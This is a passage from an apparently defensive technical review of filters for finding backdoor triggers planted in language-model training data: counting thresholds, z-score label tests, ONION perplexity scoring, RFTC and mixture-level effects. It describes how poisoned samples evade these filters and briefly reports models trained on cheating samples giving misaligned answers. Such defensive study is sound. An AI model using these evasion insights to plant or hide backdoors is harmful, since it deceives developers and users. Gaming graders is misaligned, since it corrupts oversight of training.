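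With 2,500 poisoned documents instead of half a million, the rare-character trigger made the largest model issue the command on only 0.07% of individual tries. Hu and colleagues also tested 250 documents with five combinations of model size and trigger, and none of the models issued the command after post-training. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because the two studies used different target behaviours, triggers and later training. But it does mean that the figure of 250 applies to one simple backdoor and is not a general minimum.

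The smaller runs also leave open whether the count alone matters for agents. Hu and colleagues gave three model sizes 50,000 poisoned documents each, in corpora of different sizes, again with the rare-character trigger:

| Model parameters | Poisoning rate | Prompts with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

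Neither the count nor the share explains this pattern. Each row is a single run, and chance can change the result a lot. Hu and colleagues trained three 4-billion-parameter models at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, changing only the random seed, and the results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Evidence about model size is mixed as well. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the file-path trigger succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, saw the opposite trend with a poison that had no trigger. They planted a preference for one company over its rival in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Developers can't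 assume that a backdoor is either more or less likely to last in a large model.

### Why a percentage cut-off fails

In the 50,000 film reviews, a 0.5% cut-off misses the 100 copies of "plimvar". That is probably enough copies for a working backdoor, because 59 were enough in SST-2 and extra clean data seems to make little difference. In a corpus of a billion documents, the same cut-off is 5 million copies, which is 20,000 times the 250 that worked in pretraining.

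An attacker would also find it very hard to get 5 million documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues simulated what would happen to comments on public web pages as a developer collected and cleaned the text. They estimated that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen page has a 0.13% chance of getting it into the training corpus, partly because only 3.4% of pages have comment sections. Removing duplicate documents did not lower the chance. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts, which automated posting could manage. Getting 5 million in would take nearly 4 billion. On web data, a filter with a 0.5% cut-off would therefore catch only attacks that are impractical and use far more documents than a backdoor needs.

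An absolute cut-off avoids this problem, but the right number depends on the training. These are the results so far:

| Training and target behaviour | Too few copies | Copies that worked | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, wrong label | 25 (under 50% success) | 59 (89%) | Wang and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, switch to German | – | 50–90 (80%) | Souly and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, leak credentials | Under 750 | About 1,000, in many runs | Pallakonda and colleagues |
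| Pretraining, write gibberish | 100 | 250 | Souly and colleagues |
| Pretraining and clean post-training, run a script | 250 (no successes) | 2,500 (1.4% of prompts, in 32 tries) | Hu and colleagues |

The developer does not know which behaviour an attacker has chosen, so the cut-off should be below the smallest number that has worked for that kind of training. For pretraining, 100 documents is a sensible starting point. For fine-tuning or a classifier, the cut-off should be no more than about 20, the lowest number that worked in the learning-rate experiment. A cut-off of 250, the pretraining figure, would miss "plimvar" in the film reviews, as the 0.5% rule does. The cut-off also needs some margin in case spelling variants split a trigger's count.

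### How many innocent phrases a low cut-off flags

In a billion documents, a phrase reaches 250 copies if it appears in just one document out of every 4 million. Surnames and the names of villages, spare parts and minor characters in novels will all do so. Wang and colleagues' published word counts for three small datasets give a rough idea of how many words exceed a given threshold. In AG's News, which has about 120,000 training articles, 1,736 words were above the 0.25% cut-off, so each appeared in more than roughly 300 articles.

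In all three datasets, halving the cut-off roughly doubled the number of words above it. Between 302 and 842 words per dataset exceeded the 0.5% cut-off. Going from 5 million documents to 250 lowers the cut-off by a factor of 20,000. If the number of words grew in proportion, between 6 and 17 million would exceed the lower cut-off. This extrapolates very far from a pattern in small datasets, so only the order of magnitude is informative. Phrases of several words would add many more candidates.

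Deleting every document that contains one of these words would delete most of the corpus. Testing the words on a model one at a time, at one second each, would take about 116 days for 10 million words on a single machine. Comparing their counts with a reference corpus before testing shortens the list and makes a made-up trigger with 250 copies stand out.

Comparing a phrase's count with its normal count becomes less useful as the normal count rises. If a phrase normally appears in μ documents, scattered at random, chance moves the count up or down by about √μ. An extra 250 copies exceed three times that amount only when μ is below about 7,000. For a phrase that normally appears in a million documents, chance moves the count by about 1,000 either way. Real text varies even more, because people write about the same things at the same time, so no cut-off on the count will reveal 250 poisoned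 copies of such a phrase.

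## Testing whether a phrase goes with one output

A phrase may appear unusually often with one output even if it is too common for its count to look suspicious. In a labelled dataset, a filter can check the labels of the samples containing each phrase and calculate whether chance could explain them. This test also shortens the list of repeated phrases found by counting, since many of them are unrelated to any label.

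### The z-score

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, built a filter on a statistic that Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, had used to find accidental biases in datasets. For a given phrase and label, it is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where n is the number of samples that contain the phrase, p̂ is the share of those samples that have the label, and p₀ is the share to expect if the phrase and the label were unconnected. He and colleagues set p₀ to the label's share of the whole dataset. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce in n samples.

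Half of the 50,000 film reviews are positive, so p₀ is 0.5. All 100 reviews with "plimvar" are positive, so p̂ is 1 and z = 0.5/0.05 = 10. When two labels are equally common and every review containing a word has the same label, the z-score is √n.

An ordinary word scores lower as a trigger because its innocent uses dilute the connection. If the attacker's 100 reviews use a word that also appears in 300 other reviews, half of them positive, then 250 of the 400 are positive and z = 0.125/0.025 = 5. For k poisoned samples and m evenly split innocent ones, the formula becomes k/√(k + m). Some examples for the film reviews:

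| Word | Reviews containing it | Share positive | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plimvar" | 100 | 100% | 10 |
| Trigger with 300 innocent uses | 400 | 62.5% | 5 |
| Trigger with 5,000 innocent uses | 5,100 | 51% | 1.4 |
| Innocent word, slightly more common in praise | 5,000 | 53% | 4.2 |
| "Masterpiece" | 4,000 | 80% | 38 |

The test completely misses the trigger that has 5,000 innocent uses. It also scores "masterpiece" nearly four times as high as "plimvar", so a filter that deleted the highest-scoring words first would start with some of the most useful words in the dataset.

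A developer with older, trusted reviews that are already labelled could use them to correct the score for "masterpiece". He et al. define p₀ separately for each phrase, then assume it equals the label's overall share. The developer could instead set p₀ to the label's share among the old reviews that contain the phrase. If 80% of the old reviews with "masterpiece" were also positive, its z-score would fall to about zero. "Plimvar" does not occur in the old reviews, so it would keep the default p₀ of 0.5 and its z-score of 10.

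### Allowing for thousands of tests

By chance alone, one word in a hundred has a z-score above 2.33. A filter that used this cut-off on 28,000 words would flag about 280 of them even if none were related to the labels. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues applied it to 28,000 words with a total risk of 1%, which gives a cut-off of about 4.96. The trigger with 300 innocent uses scores just above this, so the filter would flag it but not the innocent word with a score of 4.2.

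Testing longer phrases raises the cut-off only a little. The 50,000 reviews contain about 10 million words, so they have at most about 10 million different 5-grams. The corrected cut-off for that many phrases is about 6.0. If the two labels are equally common, a five-word trigger would reach this cut-off with 36 copies, all under the same label.

For single words, the cut-off of 4.96 requires at least 25 copies, slightly more than the 20 at which a cautious counting filter would start flagging words. Part of the gap arises because the z-score relies on an approximation that is poor for small samples. An exact binomial calculation would flag a word after 22 copies.

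The correction protects only against chance, and many innocent words have a real connection with a label. *CKBP v2* (2023) applied the same test, with the same 1% risk, to its collection of statements about everyday life, labelled plausible or implausible. It ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times, but 83 of the 3,852 words in the vocabulary still passed, even though nobody had planted a trigger there, as far as anyone knows.

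This problem grows with the dataset. Gardner and colleagues show mathematically that if people's habits make a word slightly more common under one label, collecting more data in the same way shrinks the standard error but not the imbalance. The word whose reviews were 53% positive would pass the cut-off of 4.96 once it appeared in about 6,800 reviews. In SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled by how the second relates to the first, the two highest-scoring words for the label "neutral" were "for" and "to".

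Ranking words by the share p̂ alone has the opposite fault. Earlier researchers often used pointwise mutual information, log(p̂/p₀), which gives a word that occurs only once, in a positive review, the same score as "plimvar". A filter can instead require both a z-score above 5 and a share above, say, 95%. This would flag "plimvar" but not "masterpiece", "for" or most one-off words. It would also miss the trigger with 300 innocent uses, because only 62.5% of the reviews containing it are positive.

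### How well the test found planted triggers

He et al. poisoned 20% of the training samples in four datasets: a 67,349-sample version of SST-2, social media posts labelled offensive or not (OLID), news articles on four topics (AG News), and question-sentence pairs (QNLI). They used three kinds of trigger: a handful of rare strings such as "cf", a fixed sentence, and a grammatical pattern that begins with a subordinate clause. For the third kind, a program rewrote the poisoned samples to fit the pattern.

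They built two versions of the filter. The word version calculates a z-score for every word and label, then deletes the samples in which a suspicious word occurs with its label. In the syntax version, a parser first draws each sentence as a tree that divides it into clauses, phrases and finally words. The filter then scores every route from the top of the tree down to a word's part of speech, for example from a noun phrase through an adjective phrase to an adverb. These were the ranges across the four datasets:

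| Trigger | Miss rate, word version | False alarm rate, word version | Miss rate, syntax version | False alarm rate, syntax version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0% | 0–3.6% | 49.4–84.0% | 15.4–37.6% |
| Fixed sentence | 0% | 0.3–24.6% | 0.5–13.6% | 3.2–29.1% |
| Grammatical pattern | 0.5–25.9% | 1.1–26.5% | 0.5–10.6% | 7.3–25.0% |

The word version found every sample with an inserted word or sentence. Its 24.6% false alarm rate came from SST-2, where the inserted sentence was "I watched this movie". Those words are common in film reviews, and the filter presumably flagged some of them individually and deleted clean reviews that contained them. Scoring the sentence as a single phrase would avoid this.

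Scoring only longer phrases would not work either. When He and colleagues scored pairs of words instead of single words, the filter still stopped the fixed-sentence attack, but the rare-word attack succeeded 100% of the time on both datasets they tried, because the words next to the inserted word varied.

The word version also caught most samples with the grammatical pattern, even though no particular word was the trigger. Rewriting thousands of sentences to begin with a subordinate clause probably adds many copies of words like "if" and "when", and the attacker gives all of those sentences the same label. The exception was AG News, where the word version missed 25.9% of the samples. Running the syntax version first and then the word version reduced that to 7.2%, but the backdoor still survived.

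For the other two kinds of trigger, the combined filter brought the attack success rate to within 1.4 percentage points of the rate for a model trained on clean data. The filter could discard a lot of clean data, since it kept between 56% and 81% of each dataset when 80% was clean, but accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed.

### Why the published cut-off would miss "plimvar"

He and colleagues flag a word when its z-score is at least 18 standard deviations from the average z-score of all words. If no word had any connection with the labels, the z-scores would average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1. Real connections widen the spread, so the cut-off is usually a z-score of 18 or more, and "plimvar", with a score of 10, would stay in the data. With two equally common labels, a word needs at least 18² = 324 copies to reach a score of 18.

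He et al. say an advantage of their filter is that setting the threshold requires no poisoned data, but they chose 18 after preliminary experiments showed where the extreme scores in poisoned datasets lay. At a poisoning rate of 20%, SST-2 has about 13,500 poisoned samples. Even a word appearing only 5,000 times, always under the same one of two equally common labels, would score about 71, so almost any high cut-off works at that rate.

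He et al. tried triggers of medium and high frequency, and the word version reduced the attack success rate to between 5% and 9% in every case. The large number of poisoned samples also explains this result, so it doesn't settle whether the test catches ordinary words used as triggers. By the formula k/√(k + m), a trigger with 5,000 poisoned and 20,000 innocent uses scores 32, but with only 100 poisoned uses it would score 0.7.

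They also tested the word version at lower poisoning rates, using the grammatical pattern as the trigger. With 1% of the data poisoned, this version missed 17.1% of the poisoned samples in SST-2 and 0.4% in QNLI, and removed about a fifth of the clean samples in both. The attack success rate fell from 75.6% to 38.2% in SST-2 and from 87.1% to 4.4% in QNLI. Two filters based on a model's internal representations missed 99.3% and 71.8% of the same poisoned samples in QNLI.

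At 5% and 10% poisoning, the reported miss rates are all below 1%, but the miss and false alarm rates for the two datasets are identical to the last decimal, which looks like a copying error. The bigger limitation is that even 1% poisoning means about 670 poisoned samples in SST-2 and 1,000 in QNLI. A backdoor in a small classifier can work with 59, and He and colleagues tested nothing near that number. A developer worried about small attacks needs a cut-off near 5 and a way to handle the many harmless words above it.

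### Single tokens in larger models

Those experiments used small models from 2018 and 2019, such as BERT. *LoRA Users Beware* (2025) tested whether larger language models can also come to depend on a single word. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. The tests covered three model families, including Llama 3, and four datasets, including film reviews and short biographies. Adding one token per prompt, tied to a label, was enough to steer the predictions. According to the project page, this held for models with more than a billion parameters and for tokens at the start, at the end or in a random position.

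"One token per prompt" describes how little each sample changes, and does not mean that one poisoned sample is enough. When only a few tokens were present, models with a higher LoRA rank, which have more trainable parameters, were more susceptible. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, which covers the same models and datasets, notes that a phrase can also become linked to an output by accident, so a high score may point to a trigger that nobody planted.

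A word-based z-score most easily detects a single token repeated under one label. If the attacker varies the token, for instance by using a different date in each sample, no date would appear many times, and the filter would have to score a category such as "contains a date". The backdoor may also respond to parts of a longer trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines LoRA backdoors that generalise beyond the exact trigger in the training data, which is a reason to score a phrase's individual words as well as the whole phrase.

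### When the output is free text

The published method of filtering words by their correlation with labels works only for classification, because it needs labels, an objection Kim and Lee (2026) raise in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. For free text, a developer can often create labels from any yes-or-no property of a response, such as whether it refuses the request, contains a web address or is in German. The filter then calculates a z-score for each pair of phrase and property.

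Some behaviours are easier to label than others. One of Kim and Lee's own backdoors made the model refuse to answer, and each poisoned sample contained one of five stock refusals, which a simple text search would find. Another made the model answer correctly but rudely. The rude replies had no fixed wording, so the developer would first have to think of checking tone, and would then need a classifier to do it.

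The test is much stronger when the target behaviour is rare. If 1% of all responses are refusals and a trigger's 100 copies are all followed by refusals, then z = √(100 × 0.99/0.01), or about 99. If the phrase also had 300 innocent uses, three of them followed by refusals, z would still be about 50. The corresponding scores for film reviews with two equally common labels were 10 and 5.

Rare outputs also make the z-score unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs in only two samples, both refusals, would score 14. This has a 1 in 10,000 probability of happening by chance, so it would happen several times in a corpus with tens of thousands of words that each occur in two samples. The exact binomial calculation avoids these false alarms.

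A different approach is to search for suspicious responses without choosing a property in advance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, propose a two-stage filter called RFTC. In the first stage, a small reference model that can already do the task, such as translation, produces its own output for every input in the dataset. The filter splits the response in the dataset into sentences and gives the sample the score

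$$\text{score}(x, y) = \min_{j} P_2\big(y_j,\, r(x)\big)$$

where x is the input, y_j is the j-th sentence of the response, r(x) is the reference model's output, and P₂ is the percentage of two-word sequences in the sentence that also occur in that output. A sample is suspicious if its score is below 10. Taking the minimum matters because an attacker may add one short malicious sentence to a long and otherwise correct translation.

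Many suspicious samples are clean translations that the reference model would have worded differently. The second stage therefore groups the suspicious responses by their words, giving more weight to rarer words. Poisoned responses that all contain "Get out of my way!" should form a tight group, while clean translations have little in common. The filter keeps the loosest group and deletes the others. It doesn't examine the triggers, so it can find a backdoor whose trigger is a grammatical pattern or a combination of common words.

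Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two translation datasets and one set of questions and answers, with poisoning rates from 1% to 5%. In the main results it missed between 0.2% and 4.1% of the poisoned samples and removed practically no clean ones, and the attack success rate fell to zero. A further experiment with 10,000 translations, 1% of them poisoned, shows what each stage contributes. Each cell gives the miss rate and then the false alarm rate:

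| Filter | Rare-word trigger | Word-combination trigger | Grammatical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model only | 0%, 14.9% | 0%, 14.7% | 0%, 14.7% |
| Grouping only | 0.3%, 23.2% | 32.2%, 23.5% | 1.0%, 43.8% |
| Both | 34.6%, 0% | 1.3%, 0% | 1.0%, 0% |

With both stages, the filter missed about a third of the 100 samples with rare-word triggers. The main results list a 2% miss rate for what appears to be the same test. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they say grouping is unstable when there are few poisoned samples. At 2% poisoning, the miss rate was 2.2%.

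RFTC also deletes samples when the data contains no poison. Whenever it divides the suspicious responses into two or more groups, it treats all but one group as poisoned. On clean versions of the three datasets, it removed 4.7%, 0.04% and 9.4% of the samples. Deletions are therefore very weak evidence that anyone attacked the data.

The first stage depends on the task having a fairly predictable answer, as in translation, where two good versions of a sentence share many phrases. Two good poems about autumn may share none, so nearly every sample could look suspicious when requests are open-ended. The grouping stage would then have to do most of the filtering, and on its own it had false alarm rates of 23% to 44% at 1% poisoning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the quality of open-ended answers remains difficult. They also dismiss z-scores as computationally demanding, which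 is hard to accept for the word version because it needs only counts, whereas RFTC runs a model on every sample.

### Scoring the whole training mixture

Fine-tuning data often arrives as separate files from several suppliers. Computing z-scores for each file on delivery can miss a connection that is obvious in the combined data. If an attacker spreads the 100 "plimvar" reviews evenly over ten files, each file has 10 of them and a z-score of about 3.2, which is below the cut-off, but the z-score for the combined data is 10. If a file contains only positive reviews, p̂ and p₀ are both 1 for every phrase, so the formula gives 0/0 and can't single out any of them.

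The model's behaviour can also depend on the combination of data it is trained on. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports cases where training on a suspicious file alone did no harm but adding clean data made it dangerous, contrary to what developers might reasonably expect.

The main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers instructed the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The samples contained no German words. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these samples and asked it ordinary questions in English. It never replied in German, even when the question mentioned Michael.

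Next, they added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model replied in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 poisoned samples alone still produced no German, so extra training time does not explain the change. Even training on twenty times as many poisoned samples without clean ones produced German replies at most 4.0% of the time. When the researchers removed the names from all the samples, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

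Clarke and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguity in the poisoned samples. All of them contain both the name Michael and a request to continue a list of numbers, so the model can connect the tendency towards German with either one. Because the request is more prominent, the model learns something about number lists that has no effect on ordinary questions. The clean samples contain the same request without the tendency, which makes the name the better explanation.

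They express the idea in a simple regression model, where L is the share of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned samples and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean samples. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

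The experiments broadly support this. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German replies to 0%. In another experiment, the poisoned samples paired Michael with obsolete names of American birds. After training on 600 of them, Qwen3-8B answered like someone from the 19th century at most 10.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 samples with modern bird names and other users, the rate rose to 71.9%, although they found the model judging the answers was lenient.

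A third experiment used samples in which a model cheats on a task under an instruction that asks it only to satisfy the grading program. After training on these samples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were harmful or otherwise misaligned. When the cheating samples made up 20% of a training set of the same size, the rate was 15.7%. The clean samples did not need to match as closely in this experiment, since the rate was still 9.7% when a general instruction dataset replaced them.

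The language experiments used only two small models, mostly with LoRA, and data that the researchers had constructed. They did not test pretraining. The regression model does not explain why the second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned samples. But a few clear cases are enough to show that a file can pass a test when tested alone and still plant a backdoor in the final model. A developer should therefore score the combined data, and score it again after adding any new file.

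Scoring phrases against outputs would still miss the German backdoor, because every output is a list of numbers that doesn't look German. The filter could instead use the source of each sample as its label. "Michael" occurs in all 5,000 samples from one source and in none of the 100,000 others, which gives a z-score of about 316. But honest suppliers also have their own templates, greetings and formatting, so many harmless features would score highly too. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources. This would not require knowing which features are malicious, but they have not yet tested it.

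## Flagging text that looks unusual

Counts and z-scores find a trigger only if it recurs in enough samples. A nonsense word looks odd even in a single sample, so a filter that measures oddness could catch "plimvar" in a dataset with only five copies of it. The usual measure is perplexity, which a filter can use to rank whole samples or to pick out individual words.

### How perplexity measures surprise

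A language model works through a text from left to right and gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity averages over the probabilities of the words that actually came next:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here n is the number of words and P is the probability the model gave to word w_i after the words before it. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 60, the perplexity is 60. (Real models predict tokens, but whole words keep the arithmetic simple.)

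If the sentence "The plot was thin but the plimvar acting saved it" has a perplexity of 310 with "plimvar" and 60 without it, then by the formula the extra word makes the sentence about 800 million times less probable. Part of that drop comes from the word itself, and part from the words after it becoming harder to predict.

The same word would barely change the perplexity of a long text, because perplexity is an average. In a 200-word review that is otherwise just as predictable, "plimvar" would raise the perplexity from 60 to only about 65. Reviews without a trigger surely differ by more than that.

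### Ranking whole samples

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, tested whether perplexity could expose poisoned samples that do not contain the trigger phrase. Searching for the phrase cannot find such samples, yet 50 of them made a classifier label 49% of negative sentences about a James Bond film as positive. Many of the samples were not fluent English, so the researchers used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to rank the training data from highest to lowest perplexity. They then counted how many poisoned samples a person would find by reading down the list.

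A reader who checked the 622 top-ranked samples out of 6,970 would find 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, averaged over three trigger phrases. Reading 622 samples at random would find only four or five. However, an automatic filter that deleted the top 622 would miss 64% of the poisoned samples and remove 8.7% of the clean ones, and 97% of the samples it deleted would be clean. Film critics also write sentences that are hard to predict, such as "appropriately cynical social commentary aside, #9 never quite ignites", an example from Wallace and colleagues.

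A nonsense word in a short sentence should be easier to find than these samples were. In longer reviews, the averaging would hide the word, so a filter would do better to examine one word at a time.

### ONION

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a filter that measures how much each word adds to a text's perplexity. The program first computes the perplexity of the full text, p₀. It then deletes the first word, computes the perplexity again, puts the word back, and does the same for every other word. The suspicion score of word i is

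$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where p_i is the perplexity without that word. For the example sentence, with more invented numbers, some of the scores might be:

| Word deleted | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| "plimvar" | 60 | 250 |
| "thin" | 295 | 15 |
| "saved" | 340 | −30 |

A negative score means the sentence is harder to predict without the word. ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold. Qi and colleagues use clean samples to set the threshold as low as they can without hurting the classifier's accuracy. If they have no clean samples, they set it to zero, which in this example would remove "thin" as well.

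The scores of planted strings and ordinary words overlap. In film reviews, the planted strings "tq", "mn" and "mb" scored 211.49, 148.78 and 86.88. The word "soccer" in a clean review scored 86.90, so any threshold low enough to flag "mb" would also flag "soccer". The surname "Jagger" scored nearly as high, at 85.85.

In a larger test with one rare word in each poisoned review, ONION removed 76% of the trigger words. Only 56% of the words it removed from those reviews were triggers, and it removed at least one word from 29% of clean reviews. If a developer used these settings to delete every training sample with a suspicious word, and the rates stayed the same, the filter would delete about 78 of the 100 "plimvar" reviews and about 14,400 of the 49,900 clean ones.

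Long texts also lower ONION's suspicion scores and make it slow. The score of "plimvar" would drop from 250 in the ten-word sentence to about 5 in the 200-word review, though scoring each sentence separately would avoid this. A 200-word review requires 201 perplexity calculations, and the whole dataset requires about 10 million. Ranking whole samples takes only one calculation per sample. That calculation also gives the probability of every word, so a faster filter could try deleting only the most improbable words.

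### Cleaning training data and cleaning inputs

Qi and colleagues designed ONION to clean the inputs that users send to a finished model, which may already have a backdoor. If ONION removes the trigger from an input, the backdoor stays asleep. He and colleagues instead used it to remove odd words from the training data, before the model could learn the backdoor. The results were very different:

| Study | Text cleaned | Trigger | Attack success without ONION | Attack success with ONION |
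|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Inputs | Rare word | 100% | 40% |
| Qi and colleagues | Inputs | Fixed sentence | 100% | 76% |
| Wang and colleagues | Inputs | Rare word | 89–100% | 15–46% |
| He and colleagues | Training data | Rare words | 99.9–100% | 99.8–100% |
| He and colleagues | Training data | Fixed sentence | 99.7–100% | 98.8–100% |

The first two rows are for BERT on film reviews. The ranges for Wang and colleagues cover five poisoning rates on film reviews, and those for He and colleagues cover four datasets.

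A missed trigger does much less harm in an input than in training data. If ONION misses the trigger in one input, the attack succeeds on that input only. In the test by Qi and colleagues, the attack always worked when the trigger word stayed in and worked 18% of the time when ONION removed it, so the overall success rate rose with the share of triggers that ONION missed.

In training data, every missed sample helps teach the model the same backdoor. He et al. had about 13,500 poisoned samples in SST-2. If ONION had cleaned 76% of them, about 3,300 would have kept their trigger, far more than the 59 that can be enough to backdoor a small classifier. Getting below 59 would require a miss rate under 0.5%. He et al. also inserted up to five rare words into each sample, so removing one often left others behind.

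By the same arithmetic, ONION might help against a small attack. With a miss rate of 24%, 24 of the 100 "plimvar" reviews would keep their trigger, which is about the number at which attacks on SST-2 failed more than half the time. But He and colleagues did not test ONION at lower poisoning rates, so this is only a guess. A developer who tries it should delete each flagged sample entirely, because removing only the flagged word can leave a hostile review in the data with a positive label.

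Cleaning inputs also worked best against the weakest attack. When Wang and colleagues poisoned 0.85% of the film reviews, ONION reduced the attack success rate from 89% to 15%, close to the about 11% expected from ordinary mistakes. It also lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 92% to 89%. When they poisoned 20% of the reviews, the attack succeeded 46% of the time even with ONION.

### Fluent triggers

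Perplexity filters fail when the trigger reads like normal text. *RAP* (2021) compared ONION, one such filter, with two other defences and found that ONION worked well against rare-word triggers but not against a natural sentence used as a trigger, because inserting such a sentence hardly changes the perplexity.

ONION deletes one word at a time, which makes a fluent trigger sentence harder to detect. Removing "watch" from "I watch this 3D movie" leaves "I this 3D movie", which is harder to predict, so the suspicion score of "watch" would probably be negative. ONION would keep the word because it fits its neighbours, even if the sentence has nothing to do with the rest of the review. A filter could delete whole sentences instead, but it could also remove legitimate ones, because reviewers often change the subject.

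The newest measurements also show ONION catching inserted words more often than fluent triggers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, set ONION to flag about 5% of clean samples. It caught about half of the samples with inserted words on two datasets and 10% on a third. It caught only 2–6% of the samples whose trigger was a fixed phrase, a grammatical pattern or an emotional tone, about as many as flagging 5% of all samples at random would catch.

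Poisoned text can be easier to predict than clean text. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that its poisoned samples had a lower average perplexity than the clean ones, and that removing the trigger barely changed their perplexity. On such data, a filter that deletes the samples with the highest perplexity would tend to remove clean data and raise the poisoning rate. The filter could also flag samples with very low perplexity, but song choruses, legal notices and forms are easy to predict too.

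### False alarms on innocent text

Language models assign low probability to a lot of harmless text. The words ONION wrongly removed from film reviews were mostly rare. In a ranking of words from most to least common, they averaged about 637,000th, compared with 148,000th for the dataset as a whole. Names and typing errors are likely to get high suspicion scores for the same reason.

In tests by Qi and colleagues, removing a few unusual words from film reviews reduced classification accuracy on clean inputs by only about one percentage point on average. Deleting whole training samples is riskier because it removes more of some kinds of text than others. A filter that removed the most surprising 5% of a web corpus might remove most of its Welsh, along with product catalogues, poetry and posts by people still learning English.

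Code looks strange to a model trained mainly on ordinary prose because its brackets and variable names follow different rules, so *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) ran ONION with CodeGPT, which has the same design as GPT-2 but was trained on source code. A developer with mixed data could choose a suitable model for each language and type of text, then compare samples only with others of the same type, such as Welsh reviews with other Welsh reviews. But this wouldn't help much if the model had been trained on almost no Welsh, because every real word would look about as strange as "plimvar".

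The scoring model must also not have learned the trigger. If the developer trained it on the suspect data, or on web pages the attacker had already poisoned, "plimvar" might have appeared often enough for the model to assign it a high probability. A model trained on older, trusted text avoids this problem but, like an older reference corpus, will wrongly flag new names.

### Combining oddness with repetition

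Perplexity and counting fail on different triggers. The table shows what each could find in the 50,000 film reviews if the developer scored perplexity sentence by sentence and compared phrase counts with a reference corpus:

| Trigger | Perplexity | Phrase counts |
|---|---|---|
| One nonsense word in 100 reviews | High | High |
| One nonsense word in 5 reviews | High | Too low to notice |
| One fluent sentence in 100 reviews | Normal | High |
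| A fluent trigger with different wording in each review | Normal | Normal |

Experiments support the third row. The filter by Wang and colleagues, which starts from counts, identified the planted sentence "I watch this 3D movie" in all ten runs on each of three datasets. The z-score filter also caught every fixed-sentence sample in the experiments where ONION failed.

Both methods miss the case in the fourth row. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdvBDGen* that constant triggers are easy to find because they repeat, and that triggers that differ from prompt to prompt are much harder to detect. A perplexity test can still catch some varied triggers. If each review contained a different nonsense word, no word would repeat, but the reviews would still have high perplexity.

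A developer can combine the two checks by removing any sample that either one flags. This catches the triggers in the first three rows, but it also produces the false alarms of both checks. Removing only the samples that both checks flag would avoid most false alarms, but it would miss every trigger except the nonsense word in 100 reviews.

Another option is to look for repetition among the odd words. *WeDef* (2022) describes an earlier filter of this kind called BFClass. BFClass picks out suspicious words in the training data using ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that another program has swapped into a text. It keeps the words associated with one label, then checks the samples that contain them by comparing a poisoned model's predictions with and without the word.

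The first two steps would help a lot with the film reviews. ONION wrongly removed 0.63 words from each clean review on average, which would come to about 31,000 false alarms in this dataset. Most would presumably be names, typing errors and rare words that ONION flagged only a few times each. If it caught 76% of the trigger words, it would flag "plimvar" in about 76 reviews, all positive, giving a z-score of 8.7. A cut-off of 20 flagged reviews would remove one-off typing errors from the list. "Jagger" might pass that cut-off, but the label test would remove it if critics disagreed about his films.

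A fluent trigger would never appear on the list of flagged text, because none of its words look odd. The developer therefore still needs a count of repeated phrases that doesn't depend on perplexity.

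## Triggers that are not a fixed phrase

Neither perplexity filtering nor phrase counting catches a trigger that reads normally and is worded differently in each review. The poisoned samples must still share a feature, such as a sentence structure, tone or subject, or the model could not learn when to misbehave. A filter can count that feature only if the developer has a program that recognises it.

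| Trigger | What repeats | What a filter can count |
|---|---|---|
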